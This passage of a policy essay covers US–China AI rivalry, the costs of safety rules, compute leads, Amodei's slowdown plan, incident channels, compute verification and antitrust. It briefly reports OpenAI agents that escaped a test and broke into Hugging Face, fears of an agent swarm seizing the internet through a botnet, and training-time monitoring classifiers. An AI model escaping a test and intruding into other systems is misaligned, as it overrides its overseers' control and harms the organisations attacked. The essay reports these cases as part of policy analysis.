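3. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay matter more than the tests themselves. They suggested 1% of training costs.
4. The next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
5. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, a 2% cost reduces that to about 9.8 times.

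Chip exports matter far more in Alexander's calculation. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress that selling China advanced chips would shrink America's compute advantage from 10 to 30 times China's compute to about twice. Some people who oppose safety rules because of China, including David Sacks, have supported such sales. Alexander thinks their positions are inconsistent, and given these figures he is right. They could reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, but that is a different argument from protecting the lead in compute.

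The percentages mean more when converted into time. The rough formula that turned Rhodium's compute ratios into months, with compute growing fourfold a year, also gives the delay from an extra cost c:

days = 365 × log(1 + c) / log(4)

| Change | Effect | Approximate time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure laws | 1% extra cost | 3 days |
| The same, with audits and chip tracking | 2% extra cost | 5 days |
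| OpenAI's monitoring, if it covered half of all compute | 10% extra cost | 25 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring, if it covered all compute | 20% extra cost | 48 days |
| Chip sales that cut a tenfold lead to twofold | five times less relative compute | 14 months |

OpenAI's monitoring shows how quickly Alexander's estimate could become too low. Since August 2026, automated classifiers have checked every token its most capable models produce during training runs, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI said this takes about 20% of compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that the figure is a share of the inference compute being monitored, not of OpenAI's total spending. The last two monitoring figures in the table are therefore illustrations, and the 48 days is an upper limit.

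This monitoring shows that serious precautions on a dangerous model can cost ten times what Alexander allowed for, and he granted that several 10% costs together could tip a close race. It does not contradict what he wrote about the 2025 bills, because no law required the monitoring.

His starting assumption is also out of date. He assumed a tenfold advantage in compute was worth a lead of one to two years, but the measured gap in late 2026 was three to six months. Five days is still a trivial part of a six-month lead, but 48 days is about half of a three-month lead.

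Alexander's method leaves out costs that fall on users of AI. He gives the example of a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which would require schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems every year. Rules like that could slow American adoption of AI, and he thinks adoption is where China has its best chance of winning. His definition of safety rules excludes them, but a legislator voting on a package that contains both kinds of rule will have to consider the costs of both.

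Some safety measures would help the United States against China. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and that protection also keeps out spies. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent a small disaster that would provoke much harsher rules, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did in aviation.

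His estimate applies to laws that require a company to test and disclose while it keeps working. By late 2026, OpenAI and others were proposing to slow the frontier itself until safeguards caught up. Amodei's plan to let the government block a release could similarly slow a single model. Under these proposals a company loses time directly, which can't be expressed as a percentage of a training budget. OpenAI lost at most two weeks to its two-week pause and about a month to the shelved model, and an American lead of three to six months can absorb both delays. A six-month halt by American labs would use up the entire lead unless Chinese labs also slowed down, either by agreement or because they had fewer new American models to learn from.

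## Can the two countries slow down or manage the risks together?

In the second half of 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to talk regularly about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has offered to slow its companies down. Dario Amodei has published the most prominent plan for a slowdown, but he also wants to keep chip controls on China, and Beijing has attacked him for it.

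### What the governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but reached no agreement. Under Trump, the two countries resumed discussing AI alongside trade. In May 2026 they agreed to talk about safety protocols, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held under the countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China,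 US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used Trump's term, "super intelligence", and said the two leaders had agreed to use it, but China's State Council wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

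The governments disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Washington wants to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, while Beijing also wants common rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further in October and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

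Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first, broader wording would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation.

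Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement extends that principle to other weapons, but neither army can inspect the software in the other's drones, so each has to rely on the other's assurances.

### Who answers the phone?

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also have not said publicly who will staff it.

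A Cold War agreement shows what US–China cooperation on AI is missing. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also promised advance notice of any missile launch that would go beyond their own territory toward the other country. Officers on both sides could tell whether an event met those descriptions.

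AI incidents are harder to define. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead. The bank would see an attack from American computers, and Beijing might reasonably take it for a US government operation. The American side could call quickly to explain that the agents had escaped a test, say which systems they had reached and help the bank shut them out.

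For that call to happen, OpenAI would have to notice the break-in and tell the US government, and an official would have to decide it was serious enough to tell Beijing about. In doing so, the official would admit an embarrassing failure and reveal something about what an unreleased model could do. Beijing would then have to believe the explanation, even though a government caught hacking a bank on purpose could give the same one.

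A crisis call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, are right to put regular contact first, because officials who already know each other are more likely to answer and to be believed.

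Bessent's other aim for the dialogue, exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, may do more for safety than the channel. He told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to do this, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests reduce the number of incidents, and a country can share many of them without revealing how its models work.

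### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably since the summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

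By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so, while training continues. The plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts, such as those from the non-profit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, including while it trains a model. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
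2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On China, he restated his proposal as seeking coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,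 2026) lists the three chip bills he supports: the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to confirm their location.

### How much time does a lead buy?

Trump has resisted calls to slow down, arguing that it would help China catch up. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

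A country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and cut their speed in half while Chinese labs carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. In that year, American labs do six months' worth of development, so they gain six extra months for safety work. If they slow down less, the lead lasts longer, but the total gain is still six months.

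That changes if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, through distillation and published ideas. If a share k of China's progress comes from the American frontier and slows down with it, then:

time gained = lead / (1 − k)

| American lead | k = 0 | k = one half | k = three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
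| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Nobody has measured k. The table also assumes that the United States is willing to use up its whole lead, but Amodei is not willing to do that. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two". With the three-to-six-month lead of late 2026, American labs could take a few extra months whatever China did. They could gain a year or more only if China depended heavily on American models, the lead grew, or China slowed down too.

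So the United States can slow down briefly without first holding China back, but a long slowdown would require some way of doing so. Chip controls would have little effect in the next 6 to 12 months, the period Amodei is worried about, because labs already have the chips for their next models. Restrictions on rented chips and on distillation could work faster. Stopping distillation would widen the American lead, but it would also make Chinese labs less dependent on American ones, so they would slow down less when American labs did.

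In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei's critics can fairly ask which capabilities matter and how long a lead would have to last. For example, a country that feared only Chinese hacking could use the months of its lead to repair its software, and then worry less about being overtaken.

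### Do the controls destroy trust?

Beijing's reply to Amodei was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei is openly trying to widen the American lead while accepting that a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

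Xiang is right that if both countries slowed down with the chip controls still in place, China would be promising to stay behind. A government might accept that if it were very afraid of losing control of AI, or if it got something in return, but Amodei offers China little besides a lower risk of disaster.

The events of 2026 suggest that controls and modest agreements can coexist. The two governments announced their dialogue less than two weeks after the commerce ministry's attack. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to its chips, and three days later Trump and Xi met as planned. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was warm but left the chip dispute unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the truce. But neither country gave up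 anything valuable in these agreements, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on its best models while Washington withheld chips.

Export controls might even help, if Washington were willing to trade them away. In 1979 NATO decided to put new missiles in Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. Moscow walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived in 1983, came back in 1985, and signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated that whole class of missile. The deployment probably helped bring about the treaty, but only because NATO was prepared to remove the missiles. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls, so under his plan Washington could not offer to lift them in exchange for an agreement.

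### The case for a truce between equals

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that China's progress in AI is a reason for the two countries to cooperate, the opposite of what most politicians concluded. They compare AI to a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. In their view, a runner with a 9.5-mile head start should run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race.

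The point is easy to put in numbers. Let W be the benefit of winning, L the harm of losing and p the chance of winning, and give a truce the value zero. Racing is then worth pW − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when:

p > L / (W + L)

If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, a country should choose a truce over a race unless it has more than an 80% chance of winning.

Goldstein and Salib also consider a race in which each increase in the lead is worth more than the last. In their example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring a 5% gain, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. They reason that the first steps away from a tie are then worth the least, and that the rival can match them. A planner who looks further ahead might still take those steps to reach the larger rewards, so this part of the argument depends on the rival keeping up.

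Their main argument is strongest when the two countries are at real parity, and they doubted that R1 had brought them there. A country that is six months ahead will see less reason for a truce, and export controls that widen its lead weaken its interest further. But parity also makes cheating more tempting, because a small secret effort could decide the outcome.

One proposal for dealing with cheating is a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal shares of control and profit. If both governments were sure that the laboratory had the world's best models, they would worry less about secret work elsewhere. Keeping it ahead would be difficult, because American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The governments would have to match that spending or hold their own companies back.

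### Would Beijing keep its word?

Sceptics can point to a close precedent, the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union did worse, running a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

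Beijing has its own reasons to doubt a deal, since Washington reversed its ban on the H20 chip after three months and a future president could drop any informal agreement. China may find it easier than the United States to enforce an agreement at home, because it already makes companies register their public chatbots, but other governments have no good way of knowing whether it has complied. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see more room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, where each country protects itself by taking part.

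### What inspectors would have to do

Goldstein and Salib cite New START, the nuclear treaty that let the US and Russia each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. It limited each country to 800 missile launchers and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. By comparison, companies have sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

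**Counting chips.** A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could start with factory records and require each chip to report its location. Chips already in China are harder to count. ChinaTalk's estimates for smuggled chips alone range from 193,500 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so an inspector could not tell if a Chinese declaration omitted a million of them.

Inspectors can also look for sites that use a lot of electricity. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips need 150 to 200 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment for a site that big are visible in satellite images. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 need only 3 to 4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on the largest training runs but not on small ones. If the compute needed for a given result fell fourfold a year, a run that takes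 100,000 chips today would take about 6,000 in two years, so the limit would have to keep falling too.

**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Researchers have proposed a method that would not require a company to publish its model:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the parameters it is working on.
2. The company keeps a record of its training run, including the data and saved copies of the model.
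3. Inspectors choose some chips at random, repeat a short stretch of the recorded training on a secure computer, and check that it produces the same fingerprints.

Checking a fairly small sample of chips can be enough to detect a secret run. If a company used 2% of its declared chips for one, inspectors who checked 150 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips used (1 − 0.98^150). But random checks can't find chips in an undeclared building. Existing chips would also need new software or hardware to store fingerprints that their owners could not fake.

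The two countries are not equally able to test each other's models. American institutes can download most leading Chinese models and test them freely, while Chinese institutes can reach the best American ones only through paid services, if at all. Tests of released models would also come too late to enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside a laboratory. Amodei's embedded evaluators could watch for it, but neither Beijing nor Anthropic is likely to accept evaluators chosen by the other.

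Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a UN process to design the checks, drawing on experience with arms control. It also proposes an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. This would answer the complaint that Amodei's coalition of democracies would write rules for everyone else, but it is close to what Kratsios has ruled out.

A first agreement could be much narrower. Each government might declare its largest data centres and let the other check their power use and chip numbers, without revealing its models. This would show whether inspections can work before anything important depends on them, though it would not prove that either country was being careful.

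### Why should a company leader set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is already winning. Karpf concentrates on the evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have power because the government puts them in the banks. An evaluator whom Anthropic can send away, and who might want a much better-paid job there, could fail to expose problems, as the auditor Arthur Andersen failed to expose fraud at Enron.

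Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, complains that Amodei acts like a diplomat while promoting a cold war. Amodei holds no public office, and his view of China affects his company's profits. But he has pressed both governments to negotiate, and the US government can ignore his advice on chips.

In his November essay, Amodei partly meets Karpf's objection by asking Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the new rules. A company trying to write its own regulation would not usually ask for these things. Congress would still need to specify who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them. Mowshowitz criticises Amodei from the other side, arguing that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence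 and that by racing to build it the company makes others race too.

### The antitrust problem

American companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down, because the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, usually prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Good intentions are a poor defence: in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would endanger the public. Companies have more freedom to agree on common safety tests, because a test need not limit how much anyone sells.

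Six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the plaintiffs call the company leaders' public support for slowing down an illegal agreement. They will have to show that the companies made a deal, since executives can make similar public statements without one. But even a weak case can discourage companies from talking, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit receive three times their losses.

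Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of work. OpenAI can delay its own model or publish a safety test today, but an agreement with Anthropic on release dates would be risky under antitrust law. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

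### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to involve more countries. In a speech on 30 November, he called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

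The United States and China belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the compact or water it down. The United States has already asked the group not to govern AI, and China prefers to govern it through the UN. However, both countries signed a British declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed that summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

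The United States and China could easily sign a statement that humans should stay in control, since Xi and Bessent have both said so. They would find it much harder to agree on independent checks, which raise all the problems of inspection. Disclosing incidents falls between the two in difficulty. If the G20 agreed on what counts as an AI incident and how soon a government must report one, Washington and Beijing could use the same definition for their own channel without either side giving up chips or models.
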